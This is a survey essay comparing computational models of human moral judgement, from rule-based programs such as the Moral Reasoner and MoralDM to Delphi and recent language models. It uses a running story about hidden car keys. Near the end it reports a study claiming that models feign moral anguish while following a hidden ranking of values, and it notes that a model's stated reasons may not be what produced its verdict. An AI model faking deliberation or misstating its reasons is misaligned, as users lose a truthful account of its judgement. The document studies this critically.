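1. **Cause:** Did the accused cause the harm? One test is whether it would have happened without the accused's action.
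2. **Responsibility:** Does the accused have an excuse? Excuses include a pure accident, outside force, a result nobody could foresee, and a later unforeseen event that made things worse.
3. **Blame:** Did the victim suffer more harm than benefit, and does the accused lack a justification? To justify a harm, it must achieve a goal that matters more than avoiding the harm, and there must be no less harmful way to achieve it.
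4. **Punishment:** How much? The amount is proportional to the net harm, with reductions for restitution and for what the accused has already suffered.

The program cannot read a story, so a programmer reads it and fills in 22 values, such as low foreseeability or a severity of 0.5. This list is a kind of feature profile, but most of it describes how the accused is connected to the harm. A single number represents how bad the harm was, and there is no entry for duration. The closest entry to reversibility is restitution, which reduces punishment but not blame.

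*Lynch v. Fisher*, a Louisiana case from 1947, illustrates how the rules work. A careless driver caused a collision that trapped and injured a man in his car. A passer-by who came to help found a pistol on the floor and handed it to the injured man, who was delirious and shot the passer-by. The Moral Reasoner's rules classified the driver as having caused the harm through negligence, but as unable to foresee the passer-by's part in it. The model therefore excused him, while the court found against him. Anyone who sides with the court can trace the model's error to the foreseeability step.

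Shultz tested the program on 95 cases from a book on causation in English and American law, and on 58 cases that anthropologists had recorded in societies without written law. Its judgement of blame matched the final court decision in 84% of the legal cases and the actual outcome in 97% of the anthropological cases. The legal cases were hard, as only 61% of appeals failed. Both figures for the program's accuracy may be slightly too high, because Shultz also used these simulations to find and fix inconsistencies in the rules.

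To find out which rules mattered, he reversed the answer each one gave, one rule at a time. For most rules, this cut agreement with the courts to about 35%. However, reversing a rule is harsher than removing it, because it turns right answers into wrong ones whenever the verdict depends on that rule, so a steep fall was almost guaranteed.

Damaging a rule about the accused's state of mind made almost no difference to the court cases, where average agreement stayed at 83%. The program treats a harm as non-accidental if the accused acted intentionally, recklessly or negligently, so when it fails to detect one of these it often detects another. The cases from traditional societies were simpler, a typical one being the theft of a pig. They involved no recklessness or negligence for the program to detect instead, so damaging the main rule for intention cut agreement to 29%.

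A program can therefore be wrong about whether Dan meant to harm Maria and still correctly output that he is to blame, because it classifies him as careless. Shultz recommends comparing the program's intermediate conclusions with those of ordinary readers, which would expose such errors.

He also takes the 97% as a sign that the rules are largely universal, although cultures may disagree about how serious a harm is and what justifies it. But 58 easy cases that a programmer had already sorted into the same categories are weak evidence for this. Cultures also differ in how much people care about mental states, which is hard to reconcile with largely universal rules. Kupfer and colleagues propose that people work out a wrongdoer's intentions when the expected benefits, such as a more accurate judgement, outweigh the mental effort and the social risks, a trade-off that the Moral Reasoner does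 not include.

For the car keys story, a programmer would have to enter, among other things, whether Dan could have foreseen the missed wedding. If Dan's plan is unknown, the program checks for indirect signs of intention, such as whether he benefited. It could then output the explanation that Dan is to blame because he caused a foreseeable harm and had neither an excuse nor a justification.

### Comparing a new case with an old one

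Shultz doubted that ordinary people judge a case by comparing it with earlier ones. When he asked people to think aloud, they seemed to have no large store of cases to draw on. Dehghani (2009), in *A Cognitive Model of Recognition-Based Moral Decision Making*, gives earlier cases a much larger role. His program, MoralDM, is meant to pick whichever of a dilemma's two options most people in a given culture would choose. The dilemma is entered in simplified English, and a user selects among its possible meanings. The program also draws on 1.4 million facts from a version of Cyc.

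In one dilemma, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. In the original study by Ritov and Baron, 63% of participants would not redirect the convoy. Dehghani attributes this to protected values, which people refuse to trade for other things. Someone who regards life as a protected value pays less attention to how many people would live or die and more to what the action involves.

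MoralDM imitates this by comparing the options more coarsely when a protected value is at stake. If *A* and *B* are the values of the two options, then

> *A* and *B* are almost equal if |*A* − *B*| ≤ *k* × max(|*A*|, |*B*|),

where *k* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the options are worth 1,000 and 100. They differ by 900, so they count as almost equal if *k* is at least 0.9. A protected value raises *k*, and so does harm that comes about indirectly. When a protected value makes the options almost equal, MoralDM ignores the totals and chooses the option that does not violate the value, which usually means doing nothing. If no protected value is involved, or if the options are still far apart, it chooses the higher total.

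In the famine case, the program values redirecting the convoy at 900 and doing nothing at −900. It raises *k* from 0 to 1 because people would die, treats the options as almost equal and leaves the convoy alone. (The formula as printed does not give this result, because the values differ by 1,800 and the limit is 900. The program presumably calculates something slightly different.)

The other half of MoralDM looks for an analogy with a case it has already solved. It uses the Structure-Mapping Engine, a program based on the psychologist Dedre Gentner's theory that a good analogy depends on shared relations more than on superficial likeness. In one solved case, an official can withdraw money from a plant with 50 workers to rescue a plant with 500. This has little to do with famine, but the engine can connect the two:

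1. It matches moving the money with redirecting the convoy, because each causes a loss for a small group and prevents one for a larger group. Matches between whole chains of relations score more highly than isolated similarities.
2. These matches determine which things correspond. The smaller plant corresponds to the first camp, and its workers to the refugees there.
3. It copies over what is known about the old case but missing from the new one. The solution to the old case was to leave the money where it was, so the engine suggests leaving the convoy alone.

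MoralDM accepts a choice suggested by analogy only if the cases are similar enough, their options stand in the same order-of-magnitude relation, and the intentions behind the two choices have the same moral value. A harm profile would record that death is more severe and less reversible than unemployment. The analogy works by ignoring that difference, which is useful here but would be dangerous if the difference mattered.

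Dehghani counted an answer as correct if most participants gave it. MoralDM, which combines rules with analogy, got all 8 dilemmas right in one experiment and 11 of 12 in another. Rules alone got 8 right in each, while analogy alone got 5 in the first and 11 in the second, so neither matched the combination in both experiments.

The test is less demanding than it looks, because Dehghani used only dilemmas in which most people reject the larger total benefit. A program that always picked the option with the smaller total benefit would have scored 8 out of 8 in the first experiment. Dehghani also had to encode 8 of the 12 dilemmas in the second experiment by hand, and he used 4 of the test dilemmas to set the similarity threshold.

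A third experiment varied the number of solved cases from one to seven. With more cases, analogy answered correctly more often and failed to answer less often. Wrong answers rose from 18% to 25%, but this change could be due to chance.

Changing MoralDM's list of protected values lets it represent some cultural differences. This was not enough to model responses from Iran, where Dehghani gave four of the dilemmas to 270 people. Of those who regarded life as a protected value, 79% chose to redirect the convoy, and many explained that sacrificing a smaller group to save a larger one was justified. After he added a rule about sacrifice, MoralDM matched the Iranian majority on all four dilemmas. The rule is a reasonable hypothesis, but he would need new dilemmas to test it.

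The original program compared each new case with every case in its library, which neither people nor computers could do if the library held a lifetime of experience. In 2015 Joseph Blass and Ken Forbus replaced this search with MAC/FAC, a model of memory that first compares cases quickly and roughly, then makes a full structural comparison with only the most promising ones. They also used dilemmas that are easy to confuse to test whether the program should draw analogies with individual cases or with generalisations built from several similar ones.

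MoralDM chooses between options, so it could advise Dan more easily than judge him. If Maria has been drinking, her life would need to be encoded as a protected value. Alternatively, MoralDM might find a solved case in which someone locked away a drunk friend's rifle, match the rifle with the keys, and recommend hiding them. It could then explain its advice by showing how the two cases correspond.

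### A grammar of acts

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, compares moral judgement to grammar. English speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks. Mikhail thinks people judge acts in a similar way, using unconscious rules that resemble parts of criminal and civil law.

His theory starts from a short description of what somebody did and turns it into a tree. The trunk begins with a bodily movement and continues through the means to the agent's end. Side effects branch off. When someone turns a runaway trolley away from five people and onto a track where it kills one, the trunk runs from pulling the switch to turning the trolley to saving the five, and the death is a branch. If the person instead stops the trolley by pushing a man off a bridge into its path, the push and the collision are both on the trunk.

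To build the tree, one puts the events in order, works out what caused what, identifies the good and bad effects, and infers what the agent intended. If the description leaves the intention open, then under the theory one presumes that the agent aimed at the good effects. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) illustrate how inferring intention can affect moral judgement. Suppose you raise your hand and hit someone who has suddenly got up from her chair. People may judge you more harshly if you raised your hand to hit her than if you were trying to answer a question.

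The theory then applies rules to the tree. One prohibits intentional battery, which is harmful contact with someone's body without their consent. Pushing the man breaks this rule because the contact is a means to the agent's end. Turning the trolley also leads to harmful contact, but as a side effect. The theory permits this if the good effects outweigh the bad and could not be achieved in a less harmful way.

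Mikhail, Marc Hauser and others tested such cases in an internet survey published in 2007. Of the participants, 85% judged it permissible to turn the trolley, but only 12% judged it permissible to push the man. Two subtler cases used a side track that loops back towards the five. In one, a heavy man on the loop stops the trolley with his body. In the other, a heavy object stops it, and a man happens to be standing in front of the object. The man is a means only in the first case, and 56% of participants permitted turning the trolley there, compared with 72% in the second. The difference is in the direction the theory predicts, but more than half of the participants still permitted an act that the theory classifies as intentional battery.

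Dan never touches Maria, so the rule against battery does not apply to him. The theory would need another prohibition, perhaps against interfering with other people's property. It could then explain why hiding the keys to keep Maria at home with the dog is worse than hiding them from a teenage son, because her missing the wedding is a means in the first case and a side effect in the second. But "battery", much like PERSONATE's "Theft", labels one kind of harm, and it covers both a slap and a collision with a trolley. The tree represents in detail how Dan is connected to a harm, but not what the harm is like, as a feature profile does.

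### Inferring what someone intended

Mikhail's theory needs to know which effects the agent intended. Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015), in *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, derive this from the choices the agent had. Their model takes an influence diagram, a graph that connects the agent's decisions to their possible outcomes and to the value the agent places on each outcome. It then proceeds as follows:

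1. Find the plan with the highest expected value for the agent.
2. List the outcomes the agent can foresee if the plan goes well.
3. Remove an outcome from the diagram and find the best plan again. If the best plan changes, the agent intended that outcome. If it stays the same, the outcome is a side effect.

In the standard trolley case, saving five people is worth 5 and killing one is worth −1. The agent would still turn the trolley if doing so killed no one, so the death is a side effect. She would have no reason to turn it if doing so saved no one, so she intended to save the five. On the looping track, the trolley has to hit the man to stop. The model therefore treats hitting him as intended but his death as unintended, since the plan would work equally well if he survived.

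The model evaluates whole plans instead of single actions. Suppose an agent turns a trolley away from one person and towards five, intending to pull a second switch that will send the trolley down an empty track. The first action looks terrible on its own, but the plan kills nobody.

An observer rarely knows what someone wants, so the model also works backwards from the action. It begins with probabilities for different desires and updates them after seeing what the agent does. If *P* is the resulting probability that the agent intended harm, the part of the permissibility score that depends on intention is

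> 1 / (1 + exp(−7 × (0.3 − *P*))).

The score is one half when *P* is 30%. The full model takes a weighted average of this score and another based on lives saved minus lives lost.

The car keys story shows what the backward step can do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Dan is spiteful, and that a spiteful Dan would certainly hide the keys. (These numbers are made up.)

| | Chance that a friendly Dan hides the keys | Chance that Dan is spiteful, given that he hid them | Intention score |
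|---|---|---|---|
| Maria is sober | 5% | 69% | 0.06 |
| Maria has been drinking | 90% | 11% | 0.79 |

Dan does the same thing in both stories, but when Maria has been drinking he has a good reason for it, so his action is much weaker evidence of spite. A model like this could fill in the entry for Dan's intention, which the story leaves unknown, but it requires a number for the value of every outcome.

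Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared the model with published results for the standard and looping tracks, and ran a large study that varied the number and identity of the people on each track. People thought it highly impermissible to turn a trolley away from one stranger and towards two, but permissible if the one person was the agent's brother. According to the model, someone who kills two strangers to save one probably wanted to kill them, whereas someone who saves a brother may just value loved ones more. All these cases involve trolleys and deaths, so they don't show how well the method would work for a harm such as a missed wedding.

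### Are the features only clues?

In *Moral dynamics*, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues (2021) argue that people who watch an event infer what the agent wanted and what part the agent played in causing the outcome, and base their moral judgement on these inferences. They doubt some psychologists' proposal that people judge directly from visible features, such as how far someone travelled to push a man into danger.

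In an earlier version of the paper, Sosa, Ullman and colleagues explain the first inference in terms of effort. A rational agent acts only if the reward is worth more than the effort, so the more effort someone makes to harm another person, the more they must have wanted to. Distance matters because covering it usually takes effort, but running in circles beforehand should not count, because it does not help the agent cause the harm. Jara-Ettinger and colleagues found a similar pattern with written stories. When people read about thefts with the same result, such as a stolen wallet, they thought worst of the thief who had gone to the most trouble.

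The researchers tested the account with short animations in which an agent may push a victim into a fireball. In the first experiment, 46 people compared pairs of animations, and in 79% of their answers they judged the one where the agent made more effort to be worse.

The second experiment was less decisive. People rated 17 animations separately, and a combination of effort and causal role predicted their average ratings well, with a correlation of 0.91. But a model that used eight visible features and no mental states predicted them about equally well, even after a correction for its greater complexity. One of those features, whether the agent moved, had a correlation of 0.92 with the average ratings by itself.

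The third experiment separated the two accounts better. Effort alone was a clearly better predictor than the visible features of how bad people thought the agent was. The best model of how responsible people thought the agent was used both effort and causal role. Both later experiments measured effort using other people's ratings, so the results support the link from effort to moral judgement more directly than they support the physics that is supposed to calculate effort.

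For the car keys story, this model would need a description of what Dan physically did. It could explain why walking two miles to throw the keys in a river looks worse than dropping them into the nearest drawer, but it cannot represent why Maria cares about the wedding.

Sosa and colleagues' criticism concerns features of movement, but a similar one applies to features of harm. Throwing the keys in a river makes the loss last longer and is also better evidence that Dan wanted to hurt Maria. If people judge him more harshly for it, duration may matter only as a clue to his motives. An experiment could separate the two explanations by telling readers exactly what Dan wanted and letting chance determine how long the keys stay lost.

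### What harm profiles could add

| Model | What a person has to supply | What it can explain about Dan | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral Reasoner | 22 values for each case | Whether he has an excuse or a justification | 153 real cases |
| MoralDM | A simplified story, protected values and some solved cases | Which earlier case his resembles | 20 dilemmas |
| Moral grammar | Prohibitions and the facts needed for a tree | Whether the harm was a means or a side effect | Surveys about trolleys |
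| Inferred intention | His options and the likely value of each outcome to him | Whether his plan depended on the harm | Ratings of trolley cases |
| Effort and cause | A physical scene | How much trouble he took to cause harm | Three experiments with animations |
| Harm profiles | Inference rules and values for each feature | What made one harm worse than another | Example stories |

All six models depend to varying degrees on people to prepare their input. Whoever fills in the Moral Reasoner's 22 values must first decide whether Dan was careful and what he could foresee, and ethicists make similar judgements when they describe a case for GenEth. Genesis, by contrast, derives Maria's losses from the story with hand-written rules.

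The Moral Reasoner has had the most realistic test, on cases that real courts and communities had to decide. Harm profiles have not had a comparable test. Adding them to the Moral Reasoner and rerunning the court cases would leave most verdicts unchanged, because the program's rule for blame requires only some net harm. The program uses the amount of harm later, when it sets a punishment.

The exception is the entry for justification, one of the 22, which records whether the accused's goal outweighs the harm. The programmer enters yes or no, but a harm profile could help to derive that answer. If Maria has been drinking, for example, a program could compare a serious crash with a missed wedding. The crash is worse in severity, duration and reversibility, so the program could rank the two harms by dominance, though it would still need to estimate how likely the crash was.

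## How well do models trained on people's verdicts judge harm?

For the Moral Reasoner, MoralDM and the other models with explicit structure, someone has to decide in advance which facts matter. Researchers can instead train a neural network without naming any features. They collect short descriptions of what people did, ask other people for their verdicts, and train the network to predict the verdict directly from the description.

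On paper this is a small change to the weighted sum. A weighted sum scores a case *x* as *w* · *f*(*x*), where a programmer defines the features *f* and the data determine only the weights *w*. A neural network learns the features as well. It turns the words of the description into long lists of numbers, combines these over many layers, and assigns a probability to each possible verdict. If θ stands for all the numbers in the network that training can adjust, the training procedure looks for the θ that maximises

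> Σ log P(verdict *i* | description *i*, θ),

which makes the verdicts that people actually gave as probable as possible.

Some of the network's internal numbers may track severity or intention, but nobody chose or labelled these numbers. To find out whether severity affects the network's verdicts, researchers have to compare its verdicts on stories that differ in severity.

### Delphi

Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) presented the best-known model of this kind, Delphi, in *Can Machines Learn Morality?* They trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank, which combines 1.7 million verdicts from four older collections. Most of the verdicts came from educated, white Americans who do small paid tasks online.

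| Collection | Verdicts | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | 1.5 million | Everyday situations and rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" |
| Moral Stories | 144,000 | Short stories that contrast a moral action with an immoral one |
| Social Bias Frames | 28,000 | Online posts that may insult a social group |
| ETHICS | 21,000 | Short scenarios with clear-cut answers |

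Delphi began as T5, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. Lourie and colleagues had trained T5 further on questions about everyday common sense, and Jiang and colleagues then trained the resulting model on the Norm Bank for about three days. Common sense matters because a verdict can depend on an act's likely effects. For example, asking a child to touch an electric socket with a coin is wrong because the child could get a shock.

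A user types in a phrase, and Delphi classifies the act as good, bad or a matter of personal choice, and adds a short comment. Nobody has to write a rule for each kind of act. Its comments are that killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. A user could test Dan's case in the same way, by entering "hiding a friend's car keys" with and without "because she is drunk".

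To measure accuracy, Jiang and colleagues had three crowdworkers check each of Delphi's answers to 1,000 examples not seen in training. By majority vote, the crowdworkers judged 92.8% of the answers plausible, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, a 2025 journal article by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, repeats these figures and adds fairer comparisons. GPT-3 reached 82.8% when its prompt included example answers, which cuts Delphi's lead from 33 percentage points to 10. A good part of GPT-3's original low score was probably due to its prompt not showing what kind of answer was expected. GPT-4 reached 79.5% without examples.

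The test also favours Delphi because the test examples come from the same four collections as the training data. "Plausible" is a lenient standard too, since crowdworkers might accept either "it's rude" or "it's okay" for a borderline act.

Delphi needed few verdicts to do well. On a larger, automatically scored test, it reached 86.9% after training on only 0.1% of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 examples, and 93.2% after training on all of it. This suggests that the network's earlier training had already given it most of what it needed to predict people's verdicts.

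Jiang and colleagues also wrote 259 situations that add details to a simple act. When the details changed, Delphi's verdicts always moved in the same direction as people's, and they matched the size of the change in 74.5% of cases. One published example varies how long a baby is left to cry, either "for a short moment" or "for a long time". So a network may be able to respond to how long a harm lasts without a feature for duration, although one example is not much evidence.

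### Delphi's biases and critics

A model that learns from people's verdicts can also learn their prejudices. To test Delphi for this, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted an error whenever Delphi's answer contradicted a statement. The error rate was 1.3%, or about 105 statements, and was highest for groups such as poor and homeless people.

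When the researchers changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may have treated the first wording as a claim about how the world is, and if so, some of the 105 answers were not moral errors. Training Delphi further on 78,131 queries that the public had typed into its website reduced the error rate to 0.7% for the first wording and 0.1% for the second.

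Delphi gets some norms of other cultures right and others wrong. It correctly predicts that greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek is normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it classifies eating with the left hand in India as normal, although many people there find it offensive.

Critics object to the project itself as well as to its errors. *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling* (Fitzgerald, 2024) summarises an argument by Talat and colleagues that Delphi's outputs prescribe what people should do, when they could at most report what some annotators think. Talat and colleagues add that a society's morality keeps changing through debate, whereas Delphi's training data record one group's views at one time. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar criticism by Rystrom. The narrow range of annotators is a bigger problem if people treat Delphi as a future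 source of moral judgement than if they treat it only as a representation of its data.

Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts verdicts and is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. They also defend learning from examples, arguing that collecting many people's verdicts leaves less room for the researchers' own values than writing moral rules does. Their approach draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in people's judgements of many cases, and later added that principles of justice should correct those patterns. Delphi takes only the first of these steps, though the team also built a version with written moral rules.

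The reply about values is only partly convincing, because choosing whose verdicts to collect is also a moral choice. But much of the criticism is weaker if Delphi is a model of how one group of Americans judges. The important questions are then how accurately it models their judgements and whether it does so for the right reasons.

### Changes of a few words

A network can do well on new stories by learning which words usually appear in descriptions of bad acts. To detect this, researchers create a contrast set by changing a few words of each story so that the right verdict reverses, or by rewording the story in a way that should not affect the verdict.

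Fitzgerald made contrast sets for Moral Stories, a collection that Emelin and colleagues created in 2021. They gave crowdworkers a social norm and asked them to write a story around it, with a moral action, an immoral action and a consequence of each. Their classifier labelled about 84% of the actions correctly when given only the action, and about 99% when also given the norm, the situation and the consequence. Part of the improvement may come from how people wrote the stories, because someone who invents an immoral action is likely to give it a bad consequence.

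Fitzgerald tested a similar classifier, built on a language model from 2019 called RoBERTa.

| Change to the story | Stories | Should the verdict change? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | – | 99.6% |
| Other names or genders | 324 | No | 100% |
| An irrelevant or misleading norm | 333 | No | 98.2% |
| Slanted wording | 328 | No | 71.7% |
| A detail that reverses the verdict | 188 | Yes | 51.6% |

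The classifier probably kept its old verdict in about half of the cases where it should have reversed it. Guessing between two verdicts would also give a score near 51.6%, but the classifier was almost always right about unchanged stories. It did worst when only an object changed. In one story, a child gives her classmates cigarettes, and in the altered version she gives them candy cigarettes. The classifier was right about six of the 23 changes of this kind that Fitzgerald made.

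Slanted wording can easily mislead the classifier. Some of the altered stories state the wrong verdict outright, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space". Accuracy on these was 77.1%. It fell to 59.4% when the slant was indirect, but a changed verdict on those stories is not always a mistake. One of Fitzgerald's examples replaces "throwing away children's clothes" with "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children". The second wording mentions another use for the clothes, and people's verdicts also depend on which alternatives they have in mind.

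These figures come from a small test of an old model, and one person wrote the changes and decided which verdicts they reversed. Delphi, a much larger model, did far better on the 259 situations that its own developers wrote. Still, the contrast sets show that a model can judge ordinary test stories almost perfectly and miss the fact that makes an act harmful.

### Avoidable harm, force and side effects

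In *MoCa* (2023), Nie and colleagues tested whether language models give particular facts the same weight as people do. The moral part of the study used 62 dilemmas from four papers. They asked 25 people whether the act in each dilemma was permissible, and counted a dilemma as ambiguous if 40–60% of them said yes. GPT-4 agreed with people on 41.9% of the dilemmas, the first version of Claude on 37.1% and Delphi on 22.6%.

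People were divided on 29 of the 62 dilemmas, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would have scored 46.8%, higher than any of the models. GPT-4 did better where people mostly agreed. Given one act that people permitted and one that they did not, it would have assigned the permitted act a higher probability of "yes" 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To measure the effect of a fact such as avoidability, Nie and colleagues took the average probability of "yes" over all the dilemmas where the harm was inevitable and subtracted the average over those where it was avoidable. They did this for people and for each model.

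| Factor | What people find more permissible | Which models agree |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidability | Harm that would have happened anyway | GPT-4, ChatGPT and Claude, more strongly than other models |
| Force | Harm without direct physical force | Only GPT-4 and ChatGPT |
| Role of the harm | Harm as a side effect | None clearly |
| Who benefits | Acts that also save the agent | Claude, but GPT-4 and ChatGPT lean the other way |

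The third row would matter for Dan because a model that doesn't distinguish a means from a side effect would judge him the same whether he hides the keys to keep Maria at home with his dog or to keep his son from driving.

These averages are rough because, with only 62 dilemmas, those with inevitable harm may also differ from the others in unintended ways. A model's answers could also differ from people's just because it got the facts of a story wrong. To check this, Nie and colleagues read some of the models' explanations for answers that differed from people's. When they had the facts right, Claude, ChatGPT and GPT-4 all still seemed to follow fixed principles whatever the circumstances, and usually favoured doing nothing, even when acting would have saved more people. The researchers warn that they looked at only a few examples.

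After seeing some examples, an older OpenAI model labelled the moral factors correctly 70.9% of the time when asked about them directly. Recognising that a harm was a side effect is evidently easier than weighing that fact as people do.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

General-purpose language models learn from huge amounts of text, which includes many moral judgements, and then from people's ratings of their answers, whereas Delphi learns from a single collection of verdicts. Like Delphi, they are networks that go from a description to a verdict without a list of features.

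The more capable of these models have not reliably judged more like people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' judgements of 116 short stories with those of a representative sample of Americans, and found that each company's larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. But in *MoCa*, larger models generally agreed with people more. The results may differ because the smallest models in *MoCa* barely understood the stories, so any increase in size helped, while the models in the 2025 paper all understood them and differed mainly in how they judged.

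Models may also exaggerate people's preferences. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that the larger models mostly share people's preferences in the Moral Machine dilemmas but apply them almost without exception, whereas people are divided. Multiplying all the weights in a weighted sum by a large number would have the same effect.

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) measures how often models agree with people about basic stories separately from how they respond to changes in those stories. GPT-4o-Mini, a small model from 2024, had the highest agreement on the basic stories, at 65%. The study then altered each story in three ways and checked whether the changes that most affected people's judgements also most affected the models' judgements. Some models that often disagreed with people about the basic stories still responded to changes as people did. Others matched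 people on one kind of change but not on another, and no pattern was common to all the models. An overall agreement score would therefore be a poor guide to whether a model will respond as people do when the details of a story change.

The evidence on intention is mixed. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) gave the models classic dilemmas and concluded that they reproduced the moral weight people attach to intention and personal force. However, philosophers and psychologists have written about these dilemmas for decades, so the models could have learned the usual answers without learning to weigh these factors in other cases. In the new stories Gu and colleagues used for SimpleToM, even GPT-5 usually condemned characters for ignoring a fact, although it had correctly inferred that they didn't know it.

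Classic dilemmas are also a poor test of severity and reversibility because so many involve deaths, which are all extremely severe and irreversible. *MoCa* includes neither feature among its factors. A contrast set that varied only whether a deleted recording had a backup would test reversibility better.

Models' verdicts can also change when the facts stay the same. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, models agree well with people when prompted in some languages and poorly in others, and their judgements shift with how a question frames the story. In *MoCa*, an OpenAI model's agreement with human verdicts varied by up to 18.6 points depending on which invented person it was asked to answer as. Some of this variation may be desirable, since a model answering as a liberal activist should perhaps give different verdicts, but a change that comes only from translating the story is harder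 to defend.

*Crocodile Tears* (Hubbard, Kidd and Stupu, 2025; published in *AI and Ethics* in 2026) tested versions of Claude, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek on "tragic trade-offs", in which either choice sacrifices something important. The models described these choices as difficult, according to the Ash Center's press release, *AI models appear to recognize moral complexity*. Yet all four chose the same option in nearly 87% of the trials, consistently favouring workers' safety over goals such as protecting the environment or vocational training. In earlier research, people had chosen between the options roughly at random.

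Hubbard and colleagues conclude that the models feign moral anguish while following a hidden ranking of values. Their result does suggest a stable ranking, but the difficulty the models express could still be real. A model that always gives its most probable answer will choose the same option every time, even if that option is only slightly more probable than the other. The comparison with people is also less direct than it seems, because a group can split evenly either when each person is torn or when half are sure of one answer and half of the other. Either way, the models' uniformity is a problem for anyone who wants advice, because a user who asks four different models will get the same opinion from each.

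### Compared with harm profiles

Trained models can handle a much wider range of cases. The public has typed more than four million queries into Delphi, whereas Winston's group had to write or adapt every story for Genesis. Delphi also judges acts that harm nobody, such as wearing pyjamas to a funeral, which a program that detects only harms would miss.

There is also more evidence that trained models are accurate. Researchers have tested Delphi and its successors on thousands of human verdicts and published the failures, while the evidence for harm profiles consists of example stories. A trained model is the better choice for roughly predicting how Americans would judge an ordinary act.

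Harm profiles are better than trained models at ruling out certain mistakes. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that Delphi has trouble with unusual queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". In a harm profile, the deaths are more severe than unemployment, less reversible and far more numerous, so the dominance rule ranks the genocide as worse. The rule also guarantees that an outcome never ranks as better because one of its harms becomes more severe while everything else stays the same. A trained network doesn't guarantee this, and nobody could check every story. A profile also has no entry for the victim's nationality, so a program that uses one can be biased against North Koreans only if its commonsense rules are biased. All this depends on finding the harms and filling in their features correctly, which trained models do more easily.

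The two methods differ most in the reasons they can give. If a profile program reports that Dan's act was wrong because nobody can undo the missed wedding, it made that comparison in reaching its verdict. Delphi's comments, such as "it's rude", hardly count as reasons. A language model can write a paragraph of reasons, but these may not be what produced its verdict.

In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon (2026) compared the reasons that people and language models gave for their verdicts on 500 items based on ETHICS. The models often agreed with the majority verdict, but even then they differed from people in how often they appealed to considerations such as harm, promises, justice and what someone deserved. This supports the complaint by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar that matching verdicts are a poor measure of moral reasoning. It does not show that the models' stated reasons were false,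 because a model could reach the same verdict as people for different reasons and report them accurately. People's explanations are not always reliable either.

A better test of a stated reason is to change the fact it mentions. Suppose a model condemns Dan and gives as its reason that Maria can never attend her sister's wedding again. A tester could add that the sister will repeat the whole ceremony next week. If the verdict stays the same, either the stated reason was wrong or another reason, such as Dan's spite, was sufficient by itself. Asking how much blame Dan deserves, instead of whether he acted wrongly, would help distinguish these two cases, because a reason that contributed to the verdict should still affect the amount of blame.

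## Can a language model supply the features and an explicit rule give the verdict?

SimpleToM showed that language models often fail to use what they have correctly inferred. One option is therefore to have a language model read the story and fill in a feature profile for each harm, then have a human-readable rule compare the profiles and give the verdict. This avoids rewriting the story in simple English, which Winston's group did for its Genesis system, and anyone can apply the rule again by hand.

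*Beyond Imperfect Alternatives with Rulemapping* (2026), a case study on online hate speech, describes the general pattern, in which a program with explicit rules breaks up the problem and passes narrow questions to a neural network. The Go-playing program AlphaGo has this structure, because its search procedure uses neural networks to suggest moves and evaluate positions.

### Questions before the verdict

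In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) took an early step in this direction. They collected 148 short cases in which someone might break a rule against jumping a queue, damaging a neighbour's property or leaping noisily into a pool at a summer camp. People make exceptions to such rules. For example, 88% would let a diabetic who urgently needs sugar skip the queue at a deli, but only 3% would let a man break all his neighbour's windows for a hundred dollars.

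In their method, MoralCoT, Jin and colleagues ask InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model from 2022, about the purpose of the rule, whether the act goes against that purpose, and who gains and loses. They then add its answers to the prompt and ask whether the act is acceptable. The questions raised the model's F1, a score out of 100 that falls with both misses and false alarms, from 53.9 to 64.5. Delphi++, a version of Delphi with extra training data, scored 58.3.

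But the model's intermediate answers were poor. It scored 55 on questions about loss, 44 on benefit and 37 on the purpose of the rule, where random answers scored 42. MoralCoT also leaves the verdict to the model, so the verdict may not follow from the answers.

Kwon, Tenenbaum and Levine (2024), in *Neuro-Symbolic Models of Human Moral Judgment*, took the verdict away from the model. GPT-4 answered questions about each case, and an explicit formula turned the answers into a prediction. For the property cases, in which a stranger offers Hank money to damage something of his neighbour's, the formula was

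> P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*γ*(offer − *β* × cost of reversing the damage))).

Here *β* is the multiple of the repair cost at which half of people accept the offer, and *γ* sets how sharply acceptance rises around that point. If *β* were 2 and the damage cost $1,000 to reverse, most people would accept $10,000, but fewer than half would accept $1,500. This makes reversibility a separate feature, although some harms, such as missing a wedding, are hard to assign a repair cost.

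| Who supplies the features | Who gives the verdict | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | InstructGPT | 53.9 | 64.4% |
| InstructGPT (MoralCoT) | InstructGPT | 64.5 | 66.1% |
| Nobody | GPT-4 | 83.2 | 84.3% |
| GPT-4 (MoralCoT) | GPT-4 | 67.0 | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 | Explicit model | 84.3 | 84.1% |
| People | Explicit model | 88.3 | 88.1% |

The questions that helped InstructGPT made GPT-4 much worse. Taking the verdict away from GPT-4 avoided this loss but hardly improved on asking it for a verdict directly. (The accuracies in the last two rows also cannot be fractions of 148 cases, though they would fit 126, so those rows may come from a smaller test.)

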